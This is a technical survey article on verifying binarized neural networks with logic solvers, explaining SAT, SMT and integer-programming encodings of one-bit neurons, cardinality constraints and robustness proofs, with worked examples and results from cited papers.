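# Verifying binarized neural networks with logic solvers, and what it implies for large models

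## Binarized networks, logic solvers and what counts as a proof

In a binarized neural network, every weight is +1 or −1 and every neuron outputs a single bit. Engineers developed these networks to run image classifiers on phones and small chips. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs, became interested in them because a computation made only of bits can be written as a Boolean formula. Solvers, the programs that reason about such formulas, have improved for decades. Given a network's formula, a solver can prove that the network follows a stated rule on every input in a stated set, or it can find an input on which the network breaks the rule.

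### One-bit neurons

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, adds the products and a constant, the bias, and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the sum. A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs, and a network is a stack of layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Training starts with random weights and uses many examples with known answers, processed in batches. After each batch, an algorithm computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In an ordinary, full-precision network, all of these quantities are floating-point numbers.

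A binarized layer computes

y = sign(Wx + b)

where x is a list of inputs, each +1 or −1, W is a table of weights, also +1 or −1, b holds the biases, and sign returns +1 for zero or more and −1 for anything negative. Take a neuron with three inputs, weights +1, +1 and −1, and no bias. It outputs +1 when x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is at least zero, which happens exactly when two or more of these conditions hold: x₁ is +1, x₂ is +1, x₃ is −1. Every binarized neuron comes down to a count and a threshold in this way (logicians call this a cardinality constraint), and the translation into logic rests on that fact. Working networks are a little messier. The first layer usually reads pixel values of several bits, the last one produces a score for each class, and a rescaling step, batch normalization, sits between the sum and the sign. After training the constants of that step no longer change, so all it does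 is move the threshold or reverse the comparison.

*Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) gives the engineering reasons for using one-bit weights. They need a thirty-second of the memory of 32-bit weights, and fetching a number from memory typically takes a chip more energy than doing arithmetic on it. The arithmetic is also simpler. Two ±1 values multiply to +1 when they agree and to −1 when they differ, so a chip can replace multiplication with XNOR, the logic gate that outputs 1 when its inputs match, and then count the ones. For (+1, −1, +1, +1) and (+1, +1, +1, −1), two of the four positions match, so the weighted sum is 2 × 2 − 4 = 0. On a reprogrammable chip, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier took up about 200 logic slices and an XNOR gate took up one. On a graphics processor, the paper's digit classifier ran seven times faster with the binary routine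 than with a plain one, at the same accuracy. The plain routine was a weak baseline, though. On a large matrix multiplication, the binary routine was 23 times faster than the plain one but only 3.4 times faster than Nvidia's tuned library. According to *Zeros can be Informative* (2026), a paper on one-bit image segmentation, hardware work still aims mainly for low power and short delays on dedicated chips.

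### Training through a step

The sign function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere and training cannot use it to adjust the weights. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The network applies the hard threshold when it computes its output, but the training algorithm passes the gradient back as if the threshold were the identity function. The resulting estimate is biased. It has the right sign for one layer, but this is not guaranteed through several layers.

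Courbariaux and colleagues added a cut-off that passes the gradient back unchanged where the sum before the sign was between −1 and 1, and sets it to zero elsewhere. A gradient of 0.2 arriving at a neuron whose sum was 0.4 continues back as 0.2, but it would become zero if the sum were 1.7. They also kept a real-valued copy of each weight during training, because the updates are small and noisy and need to accumulate. A weight with a stored value of 0.03 acts as +1. Four updates of −0.01 bring it to −0.01, and it then acts as −1. When training ends, only the signs remain. A proof concerns that finished network, so the crude gradient used in training does not weaken it.

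Binarizing a network lowers its accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the standard classifier ResNet-18 gets 69.6% of images right at full precision and 42.2% when binarized with the original method. *SURGE* (2026), which keeps the straight-through estimator but adds a correction to it, raises the binarized score to 66.7%. The gap is wider for language. On a suite of language-understanding tasks, BERT, a mid-sized language model, averages 83.9 at full precision and 72.0 when binarized with the SURGE method.

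Gupta, Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond a Single Sign*, attribute the loss of accuracy largely to the sign function, which maps every value on one side of the threshold to the same bit and discards how far away it was. Comparing each sum with two thresholds instead of one raised accuracy by 1.23 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They also list techniques that other recent designs use to recover accuracy, including scaling factors and real-valued shortcuts between layers. These techniques put real numbers back into the computation, so the most accurate "binarized" networks may be some way from the purely Boolean networks that logic solvers handle best.

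### What the solvers decide

A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of values to a formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives two small examples, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". The formula (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ r) is satisfiable because it is true when p and r are true. The formula (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬q is unsatisfiable because its last two parts require p and q to be false, which makes the first part false. Both formulas are in the form that solvers take as input, a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is an "or" of literals and a literal is a variable or its negation.

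An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver handles the same problem when the basic statements are about numbers. The formula x ≤ 0 ∧ x ≥ 10 is satisfiable if its inequalities are treated as unrelated statements p and q, but no number x satisfies both. The solver therefore alternates between a Boolean search, which picks which inequalities should hold, and an arithmetic routine, which checks whether they can hold together. Each time they can't, the solver adds a constraint to the formula that rules out that combination. SMT solvers also handle the fixed-width integers of real machines, although Albarghouthi observes that exact machine arithmetic in practice takes more computation than idealized real numbers.

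Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, maximizes or minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. For example, suppose we want to maximize 3x + z subject to 2x + z ≤ 1.5, where z is at least 0 and x is either 0 or 1. Setting x to 1 breaks the constraint, so the best choice is x = 0 and z = 1.5, which gives a value of 1.5. If x could be a fraction, x = 0.75 and z = 0 would give 2.25. The whole-number condition makes these problems hard to solve, but it also makes MILP useful here, because a 0-or-1 variable can represent an "or". A verifier can use a MILP solver to find the largest margin by which a wrong class could outscore the right one. If that maximum is negative, no permitted input is misclassified.

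A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments, so a SAT solver cannot simply try them all. Most modern ones use conflict-driven clause learning, which Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, break down into branching, propagation and learning. Take the formula

(¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (a ∨ d ∨ e)

The solver branches by guessing a value, say e = true, which satisfies the last clause. It then guesses a = true. Propagation forces b to be true through the first clause and c to be true through the second, which makes the third clause fail. The solver traces the failure back through the forced steps and finds that it follows from the guess about a and does not depend on e. It adds the clause ¬a to the formula and withdraws the guess. A search without learning could reach the same contradiction again under e = false. Here, one more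 guess, b = false, completes a solution.

Every learned clause follows logically from the original ones, so if the solver reaches a contradiction with no guesses left to withdraw, it has shown that no assignment works, including the vast majority it never tried. The search can still take exponentially long in bad cases. Clause learning is also used beyond binarized networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes NeuralSAT, a verifier that works mainly on full-precision networks and combines clause learning with an arithmetic routine.

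### Refuting the negated property

To prove something about a network, a verifier looks for an exception and shows that there is none. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, gives the general form. Let f be the network, P a condition on its inputs and Q a condition on its outputs. The property to prove is that Q(f(x)) holds for every x that satisfies P. The solver receives the opposite claim,

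P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x))

together with a description of f. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no exception exists and the property holds. If it is satisfiable, the solution contains an actual input that violates the property, a counterexample.

The three-input neuron from above is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the property is "if x₁ and x₂ are both +1, the output is +1". The formula then requires x₁ and x₂ to be +1, the output to be +1 exactly when at least two of the neuron's three conditions hold, and the output to be −1. No value of x₃ satisfies all of these requirements, which proves the property without running the neuron. Weakening the condition to "if x₁ is +1" makes the formula satisfiable, with x = (+1, −1, +1) as a counterexample, because the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

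Researchers most often study local robustness, the requirement that no input within a given distance of a chosen input changes the predicted class. For one-bit inputs, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) measure distance as the number of flipped bits. Consider a neuron with five inputs, weights (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1) and no bias, whose output bit is the class. On the input (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1), every product is +1 and the sum is 5. Each flip lowers the sum by 2, so it is 3 after one flip, 1 after two and −1 after three. The neuron is therefore robust at this input for distance 2 but not for distance 3. On (+1, +1, −1, −1, +1), the sum is only 1, and flipping the first bit changes the class. Because robustness at one input does not guarantee robustness at another, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves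 robust.

For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) expresses the robustness question as one formula with four parts: no pixel changes by more than ε, every pixel stays within its valid range, the network assigns the altered image some label, and that label differs from the true one. Because the formula uses the true label, an image the network already misclassifies counts as not robust. Small changes to the formula let it cover other questions. To check whether a compressed network is equivalent to the original, the formula includes both networks, gives them the same input and requires different outputs.

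### Testing, exact verification and the middle ground

Enumeration works for the five-input neuron, which has only 16 inputs within distance 2, but not for an image. A handwritten digit in the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels, and if each may change by a single grey level, there are at least 2⁷⁸⁴ permitted images, or about 10²³⁶. Any test suite covers almost none of them. Adversarial attacks, which follow gradients to search for a damaging change, do much better than random tests, and a successful attack disproves the property just as a solver's counterexample does. A failed attack does not prove the property, which may still be false, as *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) stresses.

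A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always reaches a decision given enough time. Jia and Rinard call a verifier with both qualities exact. Many practical tools give up completeness for speed by analysing a larger set of behaviours than the network can actually produce. A common example is bound propagation, which carries upper and lower limits on each value from layer to layer. If two neurons both copy the same input bit and an output subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0. But bound propagation records only that each neuron lies between −1 and 1, so it calculates a range of −2 to 2 for the difference and cannot confirm that the output stays below 1. An exact verifier confirms this by trying both values of the input bit, but the number of such cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

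Even an exact verdict covers only what the formula encodes. Jia and Rinard point out that exact verifiers for full-precision networks assume ideal real numbers, while the networks run on rounded ones. In a separate paper the same year, they constructed adversarial inputs for networks "proved" robust in this way. Binarized layers compute with small whole numbers, so the formula can match the running program, which is probably the best argument for them. The solver must also be correct. Yang and colleagues note that tools in the annual competitions have repeatedly returned wrong answers, and they want each verdict to include a proof certificate that a separate, simpler program can check.

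How much such proofs can offer depends on three things. The first is which properties people can state formally. Nobody can write a formula for what makes something a picture of a cat, so verifiers check partial requirements such as robustness, and Albarghouthi suspects that finding the right requirements is harder than proving them. The second is scale. Yang and colleagues describe earlier solver-based analyses of binarized networks as limited to toy examples with hundreds of neurons, whereas the largest current models have many billions of weights. The third is whether making networks more discrete, perhaps all the way to circuits of plain logic gates, would give guarantees valuable enough to justify the lost accuracy.

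## How a binarized network becomes a SAT formula

Each neuron in a binarized network computes a count and compares it with a threshold, so the same method translates every neuron into logic. Narodytska and colleagues published the first exact translation in 2017. Their formula is true for an input and an output precisely when the network maps that input to that output. Most of the difficulty is in encoding the counts, because solvers take clauses as input and counts are awkward to express as clauses.

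### From a weighted sum to a count

In a finished network, batch normalization multiplies each neuron's sum by one real constant and adds another. Take a neuron with three inputs and the sum s = x₁ − x₂ + x₃, and suppose that normalization multiplies s by 0.8 and subtracts 0.6. The neuron outputs 1 when 0.8s − 0.6 ≥ 0, which means s ≥ 0.75. Because s is a whole number, this is the same condition as s ≥ 1. The rounding loses nothing, and the neuron becomes

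x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 ≥ 0

The inputs here are 0 or 1, which a solver can treat directly as false and true. Since ¬x₂ equals 1 − x₂, subtracting x₂ is the same as adding ¬x₂ and subtracting 1. The condition therefore turns into

x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2

The neuron's output y is true exactly when at least two of the literals x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true. For any neuron, a weight of +1 contributes the input as a literal, a weight of −1 contributes the negated input and raises the threshold by one, and a weight of 0 contributes nothing.

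Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks (Supplementary Material)*, also cover the case where normalization multiplies by a negative number. Dividing by that number reverses the inequality, so the threshold rounds down instead of up. With −0.8 in place of 0.8, the example becomes s ≤ −0.75, which rounds down to s ≤ −1, and y is true only when none of the three literals is true. "At most b of n literals are true" means the same as "at least n − b of their negations are true", so a solver needs to support only one of the two forms. If the multiplier is exactly zero, the output is a constant.

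Networks that use −1 and +1 need one more conversion. When t of a neuron's n literals are true, its sum is 2t − n, so the condition "the sum is at least C" becomes "t is at least (C + n)/2, rounded up". Narodytska and colleagues use this conversion. Jia and Rinard instead train their networks with 0 and 1 from the start. One reason is that convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across an image, pad its border with zeros, which a network of −1s and +1s does not allow.

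### Why direct clauses fail

For the three-input neuron, six clauses express the condition completely:

(¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ y) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ y) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ y)

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬y) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬y)

The clauses in the top row make y true whenever any two of the literals x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true. If y is true, the clauses in the bottom row prevent any two of these literals from both being false, so at least two must be true.

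For n inputs and a threshold of k, the same method needs one clause for every group of k literals and one for every group of n − k + 1, a total of

C(n, k) + C(n, n − k + 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Ten inputs with a threshold of 5 need 462 clauses, and twenty inputs with a threshold of 10 need 352,716. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, the total is about 2 × 10²⁹. Dropping clauses doesn't help, because each one rules out an assignment that all the others allow. The method is cheap only at the extremes. A threshold of 1, for example, makes the neuron a plain "or" and takes n + 1 clauses. Unfortunately, a neuron whose −1s and +1s must sum to zero or more has its threshold right in the middle.

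### Counters and sorting networks

The standard remedy is to give the formula extra variables that hold intermediate results. Sinz, in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*, describes a sequential counter, which goes through the literals one at a time and keeps a running total. Narodytska and colleagues adapted it for neurons. Let r(i, j) mean "at least j of the first i literals are true". This holds if the first i − 1 literals already contained j true ones, or if they contained j − 1 and literal i is true as well:

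r(i, j) ⇔ r(i − 1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i − 1, j − 1))

Each such line becomes a few short clauses, and a final line sets y equal to r(n, k). If all three inputs of the example neuron are 1, the literals x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true, false and true. Then r(1, 1) and r(2, 1) are true and r(2, 2) is false. The third literal makes r(3, 2) true, so y is true. The counter needs roughly n × k extra variables, and the number of clauses grows at the same rate.

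*Cardinality Networks and their Applications*, by Asín, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, introduced a construction that sorts the inputs instead of counting them. In a cardinality network, clauses encode a circuit that moves all the true values to the front of a list, so output k is true exactly when at least k inputs are. The smallest building block sorts two bits, a and b, into "a or b" followed by "a and b". Larger blocks merge two sorted lists by merging their odd-numbered and even-numbered entries separately and then comparing neighbours. To save clauses, the network sorts the inputs in groups of about k and, after each merge, discards everything beyond the first k or so outputs, which aren't needed to check the limit. For n inputs, this reduces the size from order n log² n for a full sort to order n log² k. The same network also works for all smaller limits. To tighten "at most 8" to "at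 most 7", the user sets one more output to false.

Sinz's parallel counter is much smaller than either. It splits the inputs in half, counts each half recursively and adds the results as binary numbers. Its weakness is propagation, the step in which a solver works out forced values without guessing. In the sequential counter, "at least 3 so far" becomes true as soon as three literals are true and stays true. But the last bit of a binary sum can flip with every further true literal, so the solver may infer nothing from it until every literal is assigned. An encoding is propagation complete if propagation alone finds every forced value. The sizes below are for requiring at most k of n variables to be true, with k = 50 and n = 100 in the numerical columns.

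| Encoding | Clauses in general | Clauses for 50 of 100 | Extra variables for 50 of 100 | Propagation complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct clauses | C(n, k + 1) | about 10²⁹ | 0 | yes |
| Sequential counter | 2nk + n − 3k − 1 | 9,949 | 4,950 | yes |
| Cardinality network | order n log² k | about 4,000 | about 2,700 | yes |
| Parallel counter | at most 7n − 3⌊log₂ n⌋ − 6 | 676 | 198 | no |

*Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints* (Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives smaller encodings, which need only about 4n clauses when k is small compared with n, and about 2n when it is very small, close to the minimum the paper proves. The encodings arrange the variables in a grid. If at most k variables are true, at most k columns contain a true one, so the formula can copy those columns into a much narrower grid and count there. This is little help for neurons with thresholds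 near n/2, because Sinz's parallel counter is still the smallest known encoding for large k. The new encodings also give up propagation completeness, but one of them was still competitive on some benchmarks. Krapivin and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the usual view that good performance depends on that property.

Most of this literature deals with constraints that must hold. A neuron's count may or may not reach its threshold, and the formula has to make y true exactly when it does. Boudane, Jabbour and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Encodings of Conditional Cardinality Constraints*, point out that research on efficient encodings had overlooked constraints that sit inside a larger formula like this. With the sequential counter, encoding both directions of the link between y and the count takes roughly twice as many clauses as encoding one. A neuron that reads all 784 pixels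 of a one-bit digit image, with a threshold of 392, needs about 307,000 extra variables, and a layer of 100 such neurons needs more than 30 million.

A threshold of 5 would cut the figure for one neuron to about 3,900, so Jia and Rinard add a penalty during training that pushes thresholds down. They argue that low thresholds should also help because a solver reaches a low limit after assigning fewer inputs, and because a neuron whose threshold is far from n/2 gives the same output on most inputs, which makes its value easier to predict.

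### Keeping the neuron whole

Another option is to change the solver so that it accepts the count as it stands. Pseudo-Boolean solvers work with linear inequalities over 0-or-1 variables and allow whole-number coefficients. Jia and Rinard show that two inequalities are enough for a neuron with literals l₁ to lₙ and threshold k:

l₁ + … + lₙ + k·¬y ≥ k

l₁ + … + lₙ ≤ k − 1 + (n − k + 1)·y

If y is true, the top inequality requires at least k true literals, and the bottom one allows any number up to n. If y is false, the top inequality always holds, and the bottom one allows at most k − 1 true literals. The example neuron becomes x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ + 2·¬y ≥ 2 and x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 + 2y, with no extra variables.

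Jia and Rinard's own solver, MiniSatCS, builds the neuron into an ordinary SAT solver as a new kind of constraint. Clause learning still works because it only requires that the solver can draw conclusions from each constraint and explain them, even if the constraint isn't a clause. Yang and colleagues later built a second solver of this type, CryptoMiniSat-BNN. For each neuron, it tracks the number T of literals that are already true and the number U that are still unassigned, and it applies two rules.

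- **Infer the output.** If T ≥ k, y must be true. If T + U < k, the threshold is out of reach and y must be false.
- **Infer the inputs.** If y is true and T + U = k, every unassigned literal must be true. If y is false and T = k − 1, every unassigned literal must be false.

If a rule would give a variable the opposite of its assigned value, the solver has found a conflict. Suppose that in the example neuron the solver has set y to false and x₃ to true. Because y is false, the number of true literals must stay below the threshold of 2. One is already true, so the other two must be false, which makes x₁ false and x₂ true. The six clauses would give the same result, but here the solver only compares two small numbers, which is no harder for a neuron with 1,000 inputs.

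To learn from a conflict, the solver still needs a clause that explains it. Suppose y is false although three literals a, b and c are true and the threshold is 2. MiniSatCS would include all three literals and produce (y ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c). CryptoMiniSat-BNN includes only as many as the threshold requires and produces (y ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), which is shorter and rules out more assignments. It is also one of the clauses in the impractically large direct encoding above. A native solver in effect has all 10²⁹ of those clauses available but writes out only the few that its search uses.

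In Jia and Rinard's tests, a SAT solver with native handling was more than a hundred times faster than an unmodified one. But standard proof formats have no step for the inferences native handling adds, so a separate program cannot check the result without new tools.

### Pixels and class scores

Hidden layers take in single bits, but a pixel usually has many grey levels. Jia and Rinard first round each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step, which turns it into a whole number v. If the allowed perturbation lets v range from a to b, they introduce b − a new bits and write

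v = a + t₁ + t₂ + … + t₍b₋a₎

A pixel with value 120 that may change by 2 in either direction ranges from 118 to 122. Four bits can encode this range if the number of ones is the amount above 118. Six patterns have two ones, so any of them could represent 120, and a solver might waste time on all of them. Clauses of the form tᵢ ∨ ¬tⱼ, for every i smaller than j, force the ones to come first, so 120 is always 1100 and 121 is always 1110. This is called a thermometer encoding because the ones fill up from one end.

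This encoding keeps first-layer neurons as simple counts. For example, a neuron might output 1 when v₁ − v₂ ≥ 3, where v₁ runs from 118 to 122 and v₂ from 117 to 119. The fixed parts contribute 118 − 117 = 1, so the sum of v₁'s four bits minus the sum of v₂'s two bits must be at least 2. Negating v₂'s bits turns this into the condition that at least four of the six literals are true. The formula covers only the permitted range around one image, so a pixel that cannot change adds only a constant.

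The size of the rounding step therefore matters. For their convolutional digit networks, Jia and Rinard use a step of 0.61 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than twice their largest tested perturbation of 0.3. A perturbed pixel can then take at most two rounded values, so one bit is enough to encode it. A black pixel can rise only to 0.3, which still rounds to 0, so an attacker cannot change the black background after rounding. They report that the choice of step did not noticeably affect test accuracy. The proofs hold for the whole system, including the rounding, but some of the robustness probably comes from the rounding rather than from what the binarized layers learned.

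If the raw inputs are single bits, the perturbation limit is also a cardinality constraint. Each original bit is known, so a single literal can express that it has flipped, and the formula requires at most ε of these literals to be true.

The network predicts the class with the highest score in the last layer, so the formula needs only comparisons between scores. Suppose class A has weights (+1, +1, −1, +1) and bias 0.5, and class B has weights (+1, −1, +1, +1) and bias 1. In the difference between the scores, the inputs with equal weights cancel and the others count double, so A scores at least as high as B when

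2x₂ − 2x₃ ≥ 0.5

Dividing by 2 and replacing −x₃ gives x₂ + ¬x₃ ≥ 1.25. The left side is a whole number, so both literals must be true. Each comparison between two classes is therefore another cardinality constraint. Narodytska and colleagues note that a robustness query does not need the full ranking of classes. With ten classes, it needs nine comparisons with the true class and one clause requiring at least one wrong class to win. The formula must also handle ties, and Jia and Rinard count an attack as successful only if a wrong class scores strictly higher than the true class.

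The division by 2 works only if normalization scales every class's score by the same factor. With separate factors, the comparison would weight the bits by different real numbers instead of counting them. Jia and Rinard therefore use a single factor for the whole last layer. On CIFAR-10, their small network reached 55.22% accuracy with this restriction and 54.74% without it. Removing the last normalization step reduced accuracy to 52.04%.

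The complete query joins the clauses for the inputs, every neuron and the class comparison. Narodytska and colleagues also show how to search for a universal perturbation, a single change that makes the network misclassify many images. The formula for this search contains one copy of the network per image, and all copies share the same perturbation. Another cardinality constraint requires that enough copies give a wrong answer.

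### Searching layer by layer

A solver given this formula in one piece has no information about the network's layers. Narodytska and colleagues use the layers to split the formula into two parts for the search. The generator contains the perturbation limits and the first block of the network, and the verifier contains the remaining blocks and the requirement that the output class be wrong. The two parts share only the output bits of the first block, which are few compared with all the variables in the counters.

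The search first uses the solver to find a permitted perturbation and the first-block outputs it causes. It then fixes those outputs in the verifier part and checks whether the rest of the network can reach a wrong class. If so, the perturbation is a counterexample. If not, the solver identifies which of the fixed bits caused the contradiction, and the search adds a clause to the generator that forbids that combination. Suppose the first block's three outputs are 1, 0 and 1, and the first and third alone cause the contradiction. The new clause, (¬h₁ ∨ ¬h₃), rules out 1, 1, 1 as well as 1, 0, 1, although the solver never tried 1, 1, 1. The search then looks for another perturbation. Once the generator has no solutions left, the network is robust at that image.

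The forbidden combination is an example of a Craig interpolant. Given two formulas that contradict each other, an interpolant follows from one, contradicts the other and uses only variables that appear in both. Each round removes at least one pattern of first-block outputs, so the search must end. The number of rounds depends on how many bits the solver needs to explain each failure. If every explanation involved all 200 outputs of a 200-neuron block, the search could need up to 2²⁰⁰ rounds. In tests, the method solved more cases than the one-piece formula on some sets of images and fewer on others.

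### Sharing sums between neurons

All of these encodings treat each neuron separately, even though the neurons in a layer receive the same inputs. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017) used this overlap in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, released at about the same time as Narodytska and colleagues' paper but developed independently. Borrowing from chip design, they build the network as a circuit of XNOR gates, counters and threshold checks. A second circuit tests for a forbidden outcome, such as classifying one image as both a stop sign and a priority-road sign with high confidence. Standard chip-design software then converts the combined circuit, whose single output should always be 0, into clauses.

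If two neurons have the same weights on some of their inputs, they count the same matches there, and the circuit can compute that partial count once for both. Take three neurons with six inputs each, writing 0 for a weight of −1:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

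Neurons 1 and 2 can share a count over inputs 0 and 2, and neurons 2 and 3 can share one over inputs 1, 3, 4 and 5. Sharing a count over m inputs among k neurons removes m(k − 1) terms, so these two shared counts remove 2 + 4 = 6 of the 18 terms. Neurons 1 and 2 also agree on input 3, but neuron 2 already counts that input in the group it shares with neuron 3. Even neurons with unrelated weights agree on about half of their inputs, so sharing between two of them typically removes about a quarter of their terms.

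Larger groups of neurons save more per input but agree on fewer inputs, and the best compromise is hard to find. Cheng and colleagues prove that finding even the single most valuable shared count is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for SAT and thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Their proof starts from a known hard problem about two sets of points with links between them. The task is to choose a group from each set so that every point in one group is linked to every point in the other, with as many links as possible. If one set is the neurons, the other is the inputs, and links mark matching weights, this becomes the search for the best shared count. Getting arbitrarily close to the best answer is also hard, because a polynomial-time method for doing so would give a randomized algorithm that solves SAT instances of size n in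 time 2^(n^ε), for any ε above zero.

The program uses a greedy method to choose which counts to share. For each neuron in turn, it finds the most valuable shared count that uses the neuron's unused weights, marks those weights as used and moves on. It cuts very large layers into segments and handles them in parallel. In most test cases, sharing cut the solving time by at least half. Sharing can also be combined with the sequential counter or a sorting network, although replacing the counters with sorting networks brought no further gain in the first trials. The native solvers do not share counts, and they store each neuron as a separate constraint with its own two numbers to update whenever an input changes.

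## Integer programs and SMT for partly binary and few-bit networks

The SAT encodings require every sum to be a count of true literals. This condition fails when the network has real-valued inputs or shortcuts, or when every value has six or eight bits instead of one. For such networks, researchers have used MILP and SMT solvers.

### A sign neuron as two inequalities

In a MILP encoding, the output of a neuron becomes a variable y that must be 0 or 1, and linear constraints tie y to the neuron's sum. Take again the neuron that outputs 1 when s = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is at least 1. Its inputs are 0 or 1, so s is a whole number between −1 and 2. The constraints must enforce s ≥ 1 if y = 1, and s ≤ 0 if y = 0. An "if" is not linear, but a large constant, by convention called M, can switch an inequality off:

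s ≥ 1 − M(1 − y)

s ≤ My

The upper line applies when y is 1 and the lower line when y is 0. If M is at least 2, each line excludes nothing in the other case, so the encoding is correct. With M = 2, the constraints are s ≥ 2y − 1 and s ≤ 2y, which are Jia and Rinard's two pseudo-Boolean inequalities for this neuron in another form.

The choice of M matters because of how MILP solvers search. The solver first drops the whole-number conditions, which leaves a linear program, called the relaxation, that it can solve quickly. The relaxed maximum is never below the true one, so if no wrong class can outscore the right one in the relaxation, the image is robust and the search ends. Otherwise the solver picks a binary variable with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in another, and repeats the procedure on both. This method is called branch and bound, and it ends most branches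 early when the relaxed maximum is close to the true one.

For the example neuron, the relaxation allows these values of y:

| Sum s | True output | Relaxed y with M = 2 | Relaxed y with M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 to 1 |

With M = 100, the relaxed output hardly depends on the input. The next layer then receives nearly arbitrary fractions, so the solver has to branch on many neurons to recover what the relaxation lost.

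For a neuron with outputs of −1 and +1 whose sum s lies between l and u, the tightest linear limits on the output f are

2s/u − 1 ≤ f ≤ 1 − 2s/l

together with −1 ≤ f ≤ 1. On a graph, these four lines form a trapezoid around the step. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, point to an earlier encoding with a lower limit of 4s/u − 3. At s = u/2 that limit is −1, which excludes nothing, while the best one is already 0. But even the trapezoid is loose for a wide neuron. If 784 inputs can move the sum anywhere from −784 to 784, a sum of −20 allows any relaxed output from −1 to about 0.95. Most of the progress with integer programs has come from finding narrower ranges or adding constraints that link several neurons.

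### Digits and an aircraft controller

Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, built a verifier on this kind of encoding. They take l and u from the number of inputs, since k inputs of −1 or +1 must sum to between −k and k. Batch normalization, max-pooling (which passes on the largest of several values) and ordinary ReLU neurons (which output their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise) also have linear encodings, so the same program can describe a partly binarized network. The published constraints allow either output when a sum is exactly zero, which could produce a false counterexample but not a false proof.

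They trained a binarized and a full-precision network on MNIST digits and checked the full-precision one with a leading verifier for such networks. When each pixel could change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a query took an average of 0.22 seconds for the binarized network and 5.47 seconds for the full-precision one. At 0.3, the averages were 0.19 and 7.12 seconds, and the longest completed runs took 4.5 and 41 seconds. The paper reports a speedup of about tenfold, which is closer to the ratio between the longest runs than to the ratio between the averages.

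The binarized network was faster to verify but less accurate. Its test accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 98.2% for the full-precision network, and its certified accuracy at 0.3 was 61.8%, compared with 80.7%. The binarized network also first reduces each pixel to black or white. Like Jia and Rinard's coarse rounding, this leaves fewer pixels that an attacker can change, which probably explains part of the speed.

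The other test used a controller that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Lazarus and Kochenderfer simplified one of its standard properties by fixing the speeds of both aircraft, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The full-precision verifier proved the property in 41.4 seconds. A binarized controller with full-precision inputs took 2.4 seconds to check, but it violated the property. The paper's headline twentyfold speed-up seems to rest on this run. A binarized controller with 8-bit inputs did satisfy the property, and the proof took 5.7 seconds. That is about seven times faster than the full-precision proof, but the controller's training loss was about a third higher.

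### Tighter programs and fewer branches

Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, start from the tightest M for each neuron and try to shrink the search further. Earlier integer programs handled a classifier for the ten digits as nine separate problems, one for each wrong class. Kim and Luedtke add a 0-or-1 variable for each wrong class and require exactly one of them to be 1, so the solver chooses the class and the perturbation together. The objective then contains products of a class variable and a neuron output. Since both factors are 0 or 1, a new variable and a few linear constraints can replace each product.

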